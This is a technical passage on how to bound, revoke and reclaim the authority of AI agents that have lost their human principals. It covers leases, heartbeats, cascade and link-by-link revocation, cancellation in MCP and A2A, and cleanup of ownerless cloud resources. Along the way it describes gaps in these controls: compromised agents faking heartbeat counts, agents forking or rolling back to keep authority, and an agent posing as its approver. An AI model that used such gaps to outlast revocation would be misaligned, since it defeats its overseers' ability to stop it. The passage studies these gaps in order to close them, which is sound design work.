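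A short lease reduces the waiting but requires more renewals. Gray and Cheriton recorded the file traffic of one workstation as it recompiled a large program. Ten-second leases cut the messages needed to keep copies up to date to a tenth of what they would have been if the workstation had checked with the server every time. The server's total load was within 5% of what it would have been with leases that never ended. These figures come from 1980s file traffic, but in general a longer lease saves very little once each renewal covers many uses.

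Leases rely on clocks instead of messages, so some clock errors are dangerous. A workstation will keep using its copy of a file after the lease has expired if its clock runs slow, and the server will change the file too early if its own clock runs fast. The opposite errors only cause extra renewals. The clocks don't have to show the same time of day, because the server can grant a duration, such as ten seconds, instead of naming an end time, but each clock's drift must have a known limit. For AI agents, it is safer if the service that receives a request decides whether the lease has expired, because an agent's own machine may have a slow clock or may ignore the limit.

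### Heartbeats and dead-man's switches

A heartbeat is a regular signal that the sender is still present, and its absence triggers an alarm or a stop. Railways have long used a mechanical equivalent, the dead-man's switch. The driver has to keep a pedal or handle pressed, and the brakes come on if the driver releases it.

In most agent systems, agents send heartbeats to whatever supervises them. Gosmar, Coin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*, propose a common format in which a server marks an agent as unreachable after 2.5 intervals without a heartbeat. An agent that promised a heartbeat every 10 seconds would get that label after 25 seconds of silence, so one lost message would not trigger it. The label warns observers but does not stop the agent. *HearthNet* (2026), a design for agents that run a smart home, adds leases. When an agent fails, the coordinator gives its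 unfinished tasks to another agent only under a new lease. If the failed agent restarts and presents its old lease, the coordinator rejects that lease, which reduces the risk that two agents do the same job at once.

These heartbeats detect agents that have stopped running. In an ownerless process, the agent is still running well but its principal has gone, so the heartbeat has to come from the principal, and the agent's access has to end when the heartbeat stops.

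A heartbeat can also continue when it no longer shows that the agent is working. Gosmar and colleagues point out that a program may send heartbeats from one thread while its main work is stuck on another. They suggest including a counter that rises whenever the agent completes a step, but a compromised agent could send perfect heartbeats with a false count. The dead-man's switch has the same weakness. In the 2003 Waterfall rail accident in Australia, the driver had a heart attack, and the inquiry concluded that the weight of his legs had held the dead-man's pedal down. The train derailed, killing him and six passengers. Many trains now also have a vigilance device, which requires the driver to respond deliberately from time to time.

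### The arithmetic of a lease

Suppose a lease lasts *L* and the principal renews it every *h*. When the principal vanishes, the last renewal was somewhere between zero and *h* ago. The orphan therefore survives for between *L* − *h* and *L*, and on average for

*L* − *h*/2

if the principal is equally likely to vanish at any moment. With a 60-minute lease renewed every 20 minutes, that is 40 to 60 minutes, or 50 on average. If 100,000 agents have such leases, the renewal service handles 100,000 / 1,200, or about 83 renewals a second.

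Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, calculates that an agent could make about 6,000 unauthorised calls in a 60-second window. At the same rate, it could make about 300,000 in 50 minutes. A shorter lease would leave less time for such calls, but it would also raise the load and the chance of stopping healthy work.

After each successful renewal, an agent has *k* = *L*/*h* − 1 further chances to renew in time. (One more attempt falls due at the moment of expiry, which is too late.) If each attempt fails independently with probability *p*, the chance that they all fail is *p*ᵏ. For *N* agents that each attempt *d* renewals a day, the expected number of healthy agents stopped each day is about

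*N* × *d* × *p*ᵏ

The table applies this to 100,000 agents when 1% of renewals fail.

| Lease | Renewed every | Orphan survives | Renewals per second | Healthy agents stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 20 minutes | 40–60 minutes | 83 | About 720 a day |
| 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 20–30 minutes | 167 | About 1,440 a day |
| 6 minutes | 2 minutes | 4–6 minutes | 833 | About 7,200 a day |
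| 60 minutes | 10 minutes | 50–60 minutes | 167 | About one every two years |
| 6 minutes | 1 minute | 5–6 minutes | 1,667 | About one every ten weeks |

Cutting both the lease and the renewal interval to a tenth multiplies the load and the number of mistakes by ten. Renewing more often within the same lease nearly eliminates the mistakes, but it adds traffic and lets orphans live slightly longer.

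Real failures are rarely independent, because the renewal service may go down and cut off every agent at once. If agents retry as soon as it returns, they all survive an outage shorter than *L* − *h*, and none survives one longer than *L*. An orphan also survives for between *L* − *h* and *L*, because the service receives no renewal whether the principal is dead or cut off. No choice of *L* and *h* will therefore keep healthy agents running through a 40-minute outage and also stop orphans within ten minutes.

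### Leases in a spawn tree

A child agent with a longer limit than its parent could become an orphan simply because the parent's time ran out first. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, therefore applies the narrowing rule to time. If τ is how long a permission lasts, then at every step of delegation

τ(child) ≤ τ(parent)

The rule is not quite enough if τ is a length of time. Suppose the analyst gives the purchasing agent 60 minutes at noon, and at 12:50 the agent gives the stock checker 60 minutes. The rule allows this, but the stock checker's permission would run until 13:50, 50 minutes after the agent's had ended. Tallam's architecture prevents this by discarding every expired permission in the chain when it checks a request, then allowing only what remains at every level, so the stock checker's requests fail from 13:00.

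*EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents that use small language models, gives each sub-agent half its parent's time by default. A 60-minute agent can start a 30-minute child, which can start a 15-minute one. But a child that starts in its parent's last few minutes could outlast the parent unless something else stops it. Passing down an end time, as *InterSAGE* does with its identity cards, avoids the problem.

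Tallam also forbids permissions that never expire. For long-running work, a controller has to renew the permission at intervals, and the system records each renewal. Tallam tested the core of the policy engine but has not yet tried the full system on live agents.

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) describes a way to make a child agent's access depend on its parent agent still running. The parent signs a short message every ten seconds, and the child attaches the latest one to each request, together with its own signature. The service that receives the request checks both signatures with keys it already has, and refuses the request if the parent's message is more than about 30 seconds old by the service's own clock. When the parent stops, its children lose access within 40 seconds, plus any difference between the parent's and the service's clocks. Nobody has to send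 a stop signal, so this works even if the children are unreachable or the service has lost contact with the company.

Deochake tested the design by killing the agent that directed five workers running GPT-4o-mini. With ordinary one-hour tokens, the workers made 175 more calls in about 45 seconds, and their tokens were still valid for almost an hour. With heartbeats set to cut them off within 20 seconds, they made 48 calls in 12 seconds before losing access. The workers made about four calls a second in both cases, so the heartbeats shortened the dangerous period but didn't make it safer. In another test, Deochake instructed a worker to ignore authentication errors. It made ten calls after the cut-off, and all of them failed. Killing the top agent of a four-level tree cut off the other 48 agents within 16 seconds.

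A healthy tree would also freeze if no heartbeats arrived for 40 seconds, which Deochake considers unacceptable for critical work. In a simulation where 10% of heartbeats went missing, accepting heartbeats up to 30 seconds old instead of 10 cut wrongful refusals from 1.11% to 0.15%. A parent can also hand out heartbeats in advance, but its children could keep using them after it stopped. If a service's clock is 30 seconds slow, the cut-off takes up to 70 seconds instead of 40.

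The parent in this design is a program, so if the analyst leaves and the top agent keeps running, that agent will keep signing heartbeats for everything below it.

### Payment as a time limit

The wholesaler's rented server has no effective time limit, because the company pays the bill automatically. Prepayment does set a limit, since the money runs out unless someone adds more. On the Internet Computer, a blockchain that hosts whole applications, each program uses up a prepaid balance of units called cycles as it computes and stores data. A trillion cycles cost about $1, according to *Cycles & Canister Management*, a guide from DFINITY, the foundation behind the platform.

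By default, a program freezes when its balance would last less than 30 days. *Cycles management*, another guide for developers, explains that a frozen program still answers read-only queries but rejects requests that could change its data. Anyone who relies on it then has a month to notice. A top-up unfreezes the program, but if the balance runs out, the platform permanently deletes the code and data. For example, an idle program that uses 10 billion cycles a day for storage would stay active for 70 days on a dollar's worth of cycles, then frozen for another 30 before deletion.

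The Internet Computer also keeps a deleted program's identifier so that nobody can reuse it by accident. This prevents strangers from taking over the identifier, which they could do with the names of deleted Amazon buckets.

Payment does not show that anyone is supervising the program, because an agent that earns enough to cover its costs could keep paying indefinitely.

Some blockchains use deposits instead. Solana requires each account to hold a deposit in proportion to the data it stores, and refunds the deposit when the owner closes the account. The refund gives owners a reason to close accounts they no longer need, but it sets no time limit. If the owner dies without passing on the key, the deposit and the data stay on the chain.

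Ethereum's developers proposed charging rent for storage in 2018 and 2019, but it was hard to decide who should pay. A single contract may record the balances of thousands of people, none of whom has much reason to pay for the whole. An attacker could also raise the contract's rent by sending tiny amounts to many new addresses.

In 2021, Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin set out a plan for state expiry. Nodes would drop data that nobody had touched for about a year, and the owner could restore it with a cryptographic proof of its earlier contents. But a node without the old data cannot tell whether an apparently new address had an account years ago. To solve this, Buterin suggested longer addresses that include the period when they were first valid, but existing contracts assume the current length. Someone would also have to keep the dropped data and produce the proofs. Meanwhile, developers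 were working on ways for nodes to check transactions without storing all the data, which made expiry less urgent. In October 2024, Buterin still listed never introducing state expiry as a viable option.

State expiry would save storage but do little about ownerless contracts. Anyone who uses a contract would renew it, and anyone with the right proof could restore it. A thief who found a flaw in a retired contract could pay to bring it back and then empty it.

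### Who renews

A lease that a program renews automatically can outlive everyone who wanted it. Gray and Cheriton noticed a mild form of this in 1989, when they observed that a workstation that renews its leases in advance keeps doing so while idle. Caffeine, a service that publishes apps on the Internet Computer, monitors each app's balance and tops it up when it gets low. This is convenient for customers, but it means nobody has to decide whether the app is still worth keeping. Similarly, in Tallam's architecture, a controller with no owner could go on renewing permissions and keeping thorough records of the renewals.

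Who renews a lease therefore matters more than how often it is renewed. One solution is to put short automatic leases under a long one that only a person can renew. The top agent could send heartbeats every ten seconds, but only while it held a 90-day lease that a named employee renewed every 30 days by confirming that the work was still needed. If the employee left and nobody took over, the whole tree would stop 60 to 90 days later. Linking the lease to the staff directory would stop the tree sooner when someone resigns, but would not stop a cancelled project whose owner is still employed.

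People's attention is much scarcer than server capacity. Confirming 100,000 agents every month would take about 3,300 decisions a day, or 56 hours of work daily at a minute each, and employees would probably start approving everything without looking. It makes more sense to require one confirmation per spawn tree, most often for trees that can spend money or contact strangers. Small, harmless jobs could have a generous fixed time limit and no renewal.

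### What expiry leaves running

A lease limits only the systems that check whether it is still valid. An expired credential would not have stopped Ash's background scripts, and it may not stop work that an agent has already passed to someone else. Zhu and Wang give the example of a token that authorises a job in a queue or an operation that a provider has prepared. If nothing checks the token again when the work takes effect, its expiry does not stop the work. A purchasing agent could place an order in a supplier's queue at 12:59 and lose its authority at 13:00, and the supplier could still ship the goods an hour later.

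Zhu and Wang accept an expired lease as evidence that work has stopped only if the clocks can be trusted to within a stated error and the limit also covers any work derived from the original grant. The simplest way to meet the second condition is to give each queued job its own end time, no later than the agent's, and to check that time when the job takes effect, though this can't undo an email that has already been sent.

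### Forgotten dates

Expiry also stops things whose owners still want them to run but have forgotten the date. On 6 December 2018, around 30 million people in Britain lost mobile data for most of a day when equipment failed at the network operator O2. Customers of SoftBank in Japan lost service for several hours the same day. Ericsson, which had supplied the equipment to both companies, said the main cause was an expired digital certificate in its software. Such a certificate is used to verify a key or a program until a set date.

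A warning before the date would help if it reaches someone who can act. Stopping in stages helps too. The Internet Computer's month-long freeze gives people time to notice a mistake while they can still reverse it. Similarly, a company could suspend an agent's permission to make changes before deleting anything.

Organisations usually respond to such outages by automating renewal. The industry's maximum lifetime for website certificates fell to 200 days in March 2026 and is due to fall to 47 days by 2029, which is too short for most companies to manage by hand. Automatic renewal will prevent many outages, but it will also keep an abandoned website's certificate valid for as long as the server runs.

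### Services that should outlast their makers

A time limit that the maker has to renew is dangerous for some services. Second Sight, an American company, sold implants that gave some blind people a limited form of vision. It ran short of money and laid off most of its staff in 2020, when more than 350 people had the implants. Patients could no longer count on repairs, but many of the devices kept working. If the devices had needed a monthly signal from the company, they would all have failed when the signals stopped.

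Such a service can still have a lease if someone other than the maker can renew it, such as the patient, a hospital or a dedicated fund. The maker would have to arrange this while it still existed, since a lease that only a bankrupt company can renew is no better than a fixed end date. What happens at expiry also matters. If Aztec Connect had expired the way programs on the Internet Computer do, a thief would have had nothing left to exploit in June 2026, but users who had missed the deadline would still have lost their money.

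## Withdrawing authority from a tree of agents

A lease runs to the end of its term even if the principal changes its mind. If the wholesaler finds out at noon that a fraudster has been feeding its purchasing agent false prices, it has to revoke the agent's authority at once, along with any authority the agent has passed on. Revocation depends more on people than expiry does. Somebody has to know that the grant exists and have the power to cancel it, and notice of the cancellation has to reach every service that would otherwise keep accepting the grant.

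The usual method is cascading revocation, in which cancelling a parent's grant also cancels the grants of all its descendants. If the company cancels the purchasing agent's grant, the stock checker and the query agent also lose their authority, because each token depends on the one above it. When every agent has exactly one parent, this stops all the agents it should and no others.

### When an agent works for two principals

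A cascade goes wrong when the stock checker also works for the sales department, here through a sales agent:

```
    Analyst           Sales department
       |                     |
Purchasing agent        Sales agent
         \                 /
          \               /
            Stock checker
                  |
             Query agent
```

Suppose the analyst's project ends and the company withdraws the purchasing agent's grant to the stock checker. A cascade deletes the stock checker and everything below it, so the sales department loses an agent it was using. If the company instead deletes only the link between the purchasing agent and the stock checker, both lower agents keep running, because a path from the sales department still reaches them.

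*VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) calls the cascade's mistake over-revocation. The opposite mistake, under-revocation, would occur if the query agent belonged to another company and the wholesaler's system could delete only agents in its own registry. The query agent would then keep its authority after losing every path to a principal.

Let *G* be the graph, *R* the set of withdrawn links, and reach(*G*) the set of agents that a principal can reach by following links. The agents that should stop are

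reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* − *R*)

or those that had a path before the withdrawal and have none after it.

| Link withdrawn | Agents that should stop | Agents that a cascade stops |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent to stock checker | None | Stock checker and query agent |
| Sales agent to stock checker | None | Stock checker and query agent |
| Both at once | Stock checker and query agent | Stock checker and query agent |

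Programmers could easily mishandle the case in the last row. A program that checks each withdrawal separately against the original graph and then combines the results would stop no agents, because each link looks dispensable while the other is there. In random graphs, this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of nearly 40,000 batches of withdrawals. Companies are most likely to withdraw many links together during an emergency, when a missed agent matters most.

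Liu and colleagues set five requirements for link-by-link revocation:

- A revocation names one link, and not a whole agent, credential or subtree.
- An agent with another valid path keeps working.
- An agent that has lost every path stops, even if it belongs to another organisation.
- A service can check the result from signed records it already holds, without asking a central authority.
- The system calculates simultaneous withdrawals together.

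The fourth is the hardest to meet, because someone could hide a link to make a working agent look cut off. In VERA, each agent's organisation therefore signs a complete list of the links the agent has accepted, and a signed roster names every agent. A proof must classify every agent on the roster as surviving or stopped. A surviving agent must have an unbroken path from a principal, and a stopped agent may have remaining links only from other stopped agents. The checker rejected all 40 forged proofs that left out a link.

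To compare methods, Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, 20 times each. Thirteen of the 25 produced an agent with more than one parent. In 320 withdrawals where the affected agent had another parent, link-by-link revocation always kept the agent working and a cascade never did. Across all 1,960 withdrawals, a cascade stopped exactly the right agents 35.7% of the time, and a cascade confined to one organisation's registry did so 49.0% of the time.

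Liu and colleagues define the right answer as the one that link-by-link revocation gives, so that method's perfect score is less impressive than it sounds. The runs were deterministic repeats, so the 320 cases probably include only about 16 different ones. The other methods' error rates are more informative, although the researchers designed the workflows themselves. They also examined 28 LangGraph applications by other developers and found a step with more than one parent in 31 of 47 graphs, though a step in a program's flow chart does not always grant authority.

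VERA's rule assumes that one valid path is enough. A payment agent that needs approval from both purchasing and finance should stop when either withdraws, which requires a different calculation. VERA also doesn't specify how a revocation reaches services, so a service that has not received the revocation will keep accepting the old grant.

A company may want to restrict a branch before it is sure enough to revoke anything. If the purchasing agent shows signs of compromise, the stock checker's token is still valid, and a supplier that checks only the token will accept it. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) proposes that the system that authorises requests also consider the condition of the other agents on the request's path. That system could then refuse the stock checker's request or run it in a sandbox with fewer permissions, while work that came through the sales agent carries on. If it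 lacks information it needs about an agent's condition, it refuses the request. The paper gives worked examples but no experiments, and its model relies on another system to detect the compromise.

### Why a stop can look complete

Once the company knows which agents should stop, it has to tell the services they use. Much of this traffic uses two open standards: the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to outside tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets one agent hand a task to another. In both, cancellation is cooperative, meaning the recipient of a cancellation request decides whether to stop.

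Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* extension, a server must acknowledge a request to cancel a task but "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The task may still show as working afterwards, and it may finish. The client can delete its record of the task as soon as it has sent the request, so it may keep no trace of a task that is still running.

Under the 2025 A2A specification, a server will attempt to cancel a task but doesn't guarantee success, and the newer specification keeps the same wording. A firmer promise would often be false, because the work may already be past the point where anyone can stop it. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, explains that a caller gets the other agent's public description, a task number and the states the task passes through, but not the agent's tools, memory or plan. The caller therefore can't see what else that agent has started.

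Zhu and Wang give a counterexample in which every available sign of a stop is accurate and the work still goes ahead. In the wholesaler's case, suppose that the stock checker may also confirm reservations:

1. The purchasing agent reserves 500 units with a supplier. It leaves a message in a queue asking the stock checker to confirm the reservation.
2. The company cancels the purchasing task and receives an acknowledgement.
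3. The company revokes the purchasing agent's token.
4. The purchasing agent's process exits.
5. The stock checker, which still works for the sales department, picks up the message and confirms the order.

The acknowledgement proved that a server had received the request, the revocation disabled one token, and the exit ended one process. None of these affected the queue. Deleting the stock checker would have prevented the order but interrupted the sales department's work, while leaving it alone let a purchasing order go through under the sales department's permission. VERA's rule determines which agents may continue but not which of their jobs may, so it doesn't resolve this problem.

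A carrier is anything that keeps authority in effect after its source has stopped. To prove that the authority has ended, the company has to close every carrier that depends on the withdrawn grant.

| Carrier | What closes it | What is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Remote tasks and child processes | Confirmation that the task has ended, and an account of everything it started | The acknowledgement proves only that the request arrived |
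| Delegated credentials and open sessions | Cancelling the credential and any others issued from it | A service may have cached an earlier approval |
| Queued messages and retries | A final outcome for each message, and a block on new ones | The queue may have accepted messages before the block |
| Timers, scheduled jobs and webhooks | Disabling them and tracing what they have already started | A forgotten schedule can keep creating messages |
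| Reservations and operations that a provider has prepared | A final answer on whether the operation took effect | The operation may go through without another permission check |

### Proving that a tree has stopped

Zhu and Wang propose a procedure for showing that a withdrawn grant can no longer cause anything new. For the purchasing grant, which we can call version 7, it would work like this:

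1. The company retires version 7 in its central record. The same entry fixes the list of services to check and the list of messages already sent under version 7. Nobody can now issue or pass on authority under that version, but existing work continues.
2. The company identifies all the work that relies on version 7. This includes work that could have relied on another grant but did not.
3. Each service installs a fence, a check at the point where an action takes effect, which refuses anything that relies on version 7. Services do this at different moments, so an order may still get through before the supplier's fence is up. If one does, the supplier must issue a receipt for it.
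4. A shared agent may continue a piece of work under another principal's grant, but only after a new permission check on that exact operation.
5. The company matches every message on the list with one outcome. Either a named task accepted it, a fence refused it, or it expired under a limit that the service enforces.
6. Each service signs a report on its fence, its remaining work and its messages. If the reports are complete and consistent, a verifier issues a certificate.

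In the counterexample, the stock checker would still read the queued message, but the supplier's fence would reject the confirmation. If the sales department also wanted the 500 units and had permission to buy them, the stock checker could confirm the order under the sales grant.

The fifth step is necessary because two services can each correctly report that they have no work left while a message is in transit between them. The company has to match individual messages, not just totals, because one lost message and one duplicate would leave the total unchanged. The version numbers resemble Nelson's numbered epochs, but they end only the work under one grant.

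The verifier can reach three verdicts. "Stopped" means every service on the list has a working fence and the company has accounted for all the work and messages under the grant. "Not stopped" means the verifier has found something still live, such as an open task or an undelivered message. "Cannot tell" means evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory. If one service reports live work and another does not answer, the verdict is "not stopped", because the second service's answer could not change it.

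A timeout never counts as success. If a supplier's server stops responding, the order may have been lost or may be waiting for the server to restart. The company sees no response in either case, so waiting another hour gives it no new evidence. An enforced time limit is different because the company knows why the work can't proceed. Under this rule, one permanently unreachable supplier can delay the certificate forever. The company can isolate that supplier or escalate the problem, but it can't declare the work stopped.

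Zhu and Wang tested the design on 17 cases, and all 17 ended as they had specified in advance. In the most useful comparison, a worker had already scheduled an action. The action still took effect in both runs where they only cancelled the work, and in the one run where they retired the grant without installing a fence. When they retired the grant and installed a fence, the fence blocked the action in both runs. A separately written checker confirmed all 17 results. It also rejected all 44 altered versions of the records that Zhu and Wang made, even though they had recalculated the digital fingerprints so that the tampering would not be obvious.

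These tests are small and artificial. They ran locally, without outside services, and the "actions" were harmless entries in a file. Zhu and Wang also chose the cases, the expected outcomes and the alterations. The results are good evidence that the program follows its design, but they don't show that a real supplier could produce the reports it needs. A service that offers only ordinary MCP or A2A cancellation could not produce them, so a company that relied on such services would never get the verdict "stopped".

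### Agents that replace, copy or restore themselves

Revocation becomes harder when agents change their own software. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, consider agents that replace themselves with a new version, fork into several versions or roll back to an old one. If each copy inherited the full budget, the copies could together overspend it, as sub-agents can. The proposed system therefore retires the original agent when it forks and divides its remaining budget among the copies. If an agent had spent 30 of its 100 units before forking in two, the copies would share the remaining 70.

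A replacement has to retire the old version and activate the new one in a single step. If the system did this in two steps and crashed between them, both versions could act at once.

Every version also carries the identifiers of all its ancestors. When the company revokes an ancestor, it adds its identifier to a permanent list, which a separate program checks before allowing any protected action. If a descendant was offline at the time, the program blocks it when it next attempts a protected action, so nobody has to find it first. This would suit a company that has lost track of its agents' copies, as long as the copies still need something from the company's systems.

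Rolling back an agent's code could accidentally undo a revocation if the system ties permissions to the code's digital fingerprint. When engineers restore a retired version, its fingerprint is unchanged, so the system would also restore its old authority and budget. Zhu and Wang therefore give the restored copy a new identity and require fresh approval from someone outside the agent's control. The copy does not regain any budget that earlier versions spent.

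In tests, the prototype made 32 decisions to allow or refuse an action through each of two interfaces, and all 64 results were as expected. It also made the same 32 decisions when connected to modified agents from two public projects, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites its own code. But the prototype doesn't verify who is sending a request. A real system would have to, or an agent could pose as its approver.

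### What revocation cannot reach

All these designs work only at services that agree to check. If a service cannot report its status, refuse old grants or enforce a time limit, the company's result for that service is "cannot tell". A service missing from the list is worse, because the company could receive a certificate that omits it. A copy of the stock checker at another cloud provider would lose access to the wholesaler's systems but keep running.

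Revocation also can't return shipped goods or retrieve information that an agent has already passed on. The receipts in Zhu and Wang's procedure only record what got through. Cancelling an order or claiming a refund is new work that needs its own authority. A company that withdraws all authority at once may leave no agent with permission to clean up, so it should issue a separate, narrow grant for that purpose.

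Finally, somebody has to be able to revoke the original grant. An administrator can do this at the wholesaler, but if the only person with the key has died, the agent keeps its authority until it expires, if it ever does.

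## Finding and reclaiming ownerless processes

Before the wholesaler can withdraw the stock checker's authority, someone has to find the checker among everything else the company runs. Reclamation means finding ownerless processes and then stopping them, deleting them or giving them a new owner. Programmers have used a technique called garbage collection for a similar problem inside single programs since about 1960.

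### Counting and tracing

A garbage collector frees memory that a program can no longer use. One method counts the references to each item in memory and frees the item when its count reaches zero. Another method, tracing, starts from the items that the program is certainly using, follows every reference from item to item, and frees whatever it never reaches.

Suppose a company applies both methods to three agents. One translates text for a marketing manager. The other two, a price tracker and a report writer, belonged to someone who has left the company. Every night the price tracker sends new prices to the report writer, which requests details in return, but nobody reads the reports.

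| Agent | Who uses it | Count | Reached from a current employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation agent | Marketing manager | 1 | Yes |
| Price watcher | Report writer | 1 | No |
| Report writer | Price watcher | 1 | No |

Counting keeps all three, because the two abandoned agents hold each other's count at one while both run. Tracing starts from the company's current staff and never reaches them. VERA also uses a form of tracing to decide which agents should stop after a withdrawal.

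Tracing, however, depends on an accurate record of who uses what. If the manager reads the reports in a shared folder and nobody has recorded that, tracing will mark two agents for removal even though someone needs them. An outdated link in the record can cause tracing to keep an agent that nobody wants.

*Identifying Resources for Cloud Garbage Collection* (Shen, Young and colleagues, 2016) describes Pleco, a tool that applies tracing to cloud servers. Pleco starts from a single point that stands for all human users and outside applications, and finds links in login records, network traffic and configuration files. It scores each link from 0 (inactive) to 3 (very probably active). It first removes the links that score 0 and classifies any server it can no longer reach as unproductive with high confidence. Removing the links that score 1 gives the medium-confidence group, and so on. A second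 model, trained on how heavily each server is used, can move an unproductive server's rating up or down by one level.

Pleco was tested on 51 servers at IBM's research division, 18 of which were unproductive. It flagged seven servers with high confidence, six of them correctly, and 18 with medium confidence, 12 of them correctly. It therefore found every unproductive server but also flagged seven that were in use. The eight owners initially mislabelled nine servers, including eight unproductive ones they thought were productive. Pleco's map helped them correct their labels, so the final labels were not independent of the tool and may make it look more accurate than it is.

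Shen and colleagues also explain why low use alone is a poor guide to which servers are useless. Backup programs and virus scanners can keep a useless server busy, while a standby server for disasters may sit idle for years and still be essential. But Pleco looks for servers without users, and a server can have many users and no one responsible for it. To find ownerless processes, it would have to trace from people who have accepted responsibility for something, not from everyone who logs in.

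### How Kubernetes records owners

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, records ownership so that it can find and remove ownerless processes. The owners are other objects in the system, not people. For example, a Job creates Pods, the units that hold running programs, and each Pod has an owner reference to the Job. When an administrator deletes the Job, Kubernetes uses these references to find the Pods it should remove.

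According to *Garbage Collection* in the Kubernetes documentation, the administrator can choose the order in which Kubernetes deletes a Job and its Pods. By default, Kubernetes deletes the Job immediately and cleans up the Pods in the background. In the stricter "foreground" order, it marks the Job as being deleted, removes the Pods and then removes the Job, so the Job's record remains visible during the cleanup. Even this order can miss a Pod that another program creates at the same moment. The administrator can also choose to leave the Pods behind as orphans.

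Kubernetes keeps an object with several owners until it has verified that all of them are gone. By that rule, two objects that listed each other as owners would both stay, like the two abandoned agents. Kubernetes may also delete a useful object that mistakenly names an owner in the wrong namespace (a separate area of the system), because it treats that owner as absent.

Kubernetes uses finalizers for objects that need cleaning up before they are deleted. A finalizer is a marker that blocks deletion until another program has done a particular task and removed the marker. One common finalizer protects a storage volume while a Pod is still using it. If the clean-up never finishes, perhaps because the program responsible for it has itself gone, the object stays in a "terminating" state indefinitely. An administrator can remove the marker by hand, but Kubernetes' *Finalizers* warns against this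 unless they understand its purpose and have done the task another way. Heinz's *Stop Messing with Kubernetes Finalizers* explains that forcing the deletion of a volume may remove only its record, leaving the disk at the cloud provider as a new ownerless resource that continues to cost money.

Kubernetes is good at reclaiming ownerless objects, except at the top of the ownership tree. Nothing owns the topmost object, so nothing happens to it when its creator leaves.

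### The routine in cloud computing

Companies that clean up their cloud accounts usually detect resources with little use, notify the owners, suspend the resources nobody asks to keep, wait, and then delete them. Netflix automated much of this early with Janitor Monkey, a tool that searches for unused resources and disposes of them (Netflix, 2011). One of its rules marked a disk for deletion if no server had used it for 30 days. Dice's *Netflix Open-Sources ‘Janitor Monkey’ AWS Cleanup Tool* (2013) reports that the owner typically got an email two days ahead and could exempt the disk, and that the tool deleted more than 5,000 resources in a year. Netflix's replacement, *Swabbie*, checks each resource again just before deletion, in case someone has started using it since the warning.

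Google Cloud offers its customers a similar service for projects, the containers that hold a customer's servers, data and permissions. Google Cloud's *Unattended project recommender* sets out two rules:

- If a project has had little use for 30 days and nobody has used an OAuth token with it for 180 days, Google recommends deleting it.
- If a project is busy but every owner has left the company or been inactive on it for 90 days, Google recommends naming a new owner.

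The second rule is more useful for a process like the stock checker, which works every day. It might still miss the stock checker, because it applies to whole projects, and one active owner keeps a project off the list even if that person doesn't know about the analyst's server. The first rule will always flag some projects in an organisation with more than 50, however well the organisation looks after them, because "little use" there means roughly the bottom 10% of its projects.

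*Introducing Unattended Project Recommender* (Melnyk and Inamov, 2021) reports that Google first used a prototype of the tool on its own projects, and that some customers had thousands of unattended projects. The French retailer Decathlon deleted 775 projects and said that no one complained. If every affected user would have complained, this would put the error rate below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. But the announcement does not say how long Decathlon had waited for complaints, and someone who needs a project once a year might not have noticed the deletion yet. The announcement was also promoting a new product, so it was unlikely to feature a customer who had deleted the wrong project.

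### Why suspension comes before deletion

Suspending a process is reversible, and it is also an easy way to find an owner who ignores emails. Microsoft's *Moving from a ‘Scream Test’ to holistic lifecycle management* describes how its engineers, who had no reliable record of who owned which server, switched off relatively inactive servers and waited to see whether anyone complained. Microsoft's *Managing resource efficiency in Azure and on-premises datacenters* describes a gentler version, in which a server gradually loses functions until its owner responds, with exceptions for machines such as disaster standbys.

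Atlassian, which makes project management software, skipped this step in April 2022 when its engineers tried to remove a retired app from customers' sites. One team gave another the identifiers of the whole sites instead of the app, and the deletion program accepted either without a warning (Atlassian, 2022). The script deleted 883 sites, belonging to 775 customers, in 23 minutes. Atlassian had backups, and no customer lost more than five minutes of data, but restoring the sites took up to 14 days. The deletion had also removed some customers' contact details, so Atlassian could not easily tell them what had happened. It decided to introduce "soft deletes" across all its systems, so that customer data would have to go through a reversible stage before anyone could permanently erase it.

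Two years later, UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, lost a system it used every day. Google Cloud staff had left one field blank when setting it up, so the software gave the system a one-year term that nobody knew about and deleted it when the year ended. CyberInsider reports that UniSuper got no warning, because the software sent notices only for deletions that customers had requested. More than 620,000 members could not use their accounts for over a week. Sending a notice or suspending the system before deleting it would have revealed the mistake while it was still easy to reverse.

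The suspension has to last long enough for someone to notice that the process has stopped. If an agent runs once every *T* days and is suspended for *w* days from a random point in that cycle, the chance that a run falls within the suspension is *w*/*T*. Google lets users restore a deleted project for 30 days, although they may not recover everything. For an agent that prepares a quarterly report, a 30-day suspension has only about a one-in-three chance of covering a report date, when someone might notice. Suspending an agent also doesn't prove that its whole process tree has stopped.

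### When to delete

Let *p* be the probability that a process is ownerless, *H* the expected harm of leaving it, and *V* the loss from removing it if someone is using it. Deletion makes sense when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *V*

or equivalently when *p* is greater than *V*/(*H* + *V*).

Suppose an idle server costs $600 a year and has a 1% chance of letting in an intruder who does $100,000 of damage, so *H*, the expected cost of leaving it running, is $1,600. Deleting it by mistake would cost $5,000. If we treat "unproductive" as a stand-in for "ownerless", we can use Pleco's results to estimate *p*, the probability that a flagged server is ownerless, as 6/7 for a high-confidence flag and 2/3 for a medium-confidence one.

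*H* is much larger if an agent holds a working key to an AI service. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes criminals who use such keys to run up fraudulent cloud bills, costing victims hundreds of thousands of dollars. A 5% chance of a $300,000 bill gives an *H* of $15,000.

| Process | *p* | *H* | *V* | *p* × *H* | (1 − *p*) × *V* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
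| Idle server, high-confidence flag | 6/7 | $1,600 | $5,000 | $1,371 | $714 | Delete |
| Idle server, medium-confidence flag | 2/3 | $1,600 | $5,000 | $1,067 | $1,667 | Keep |
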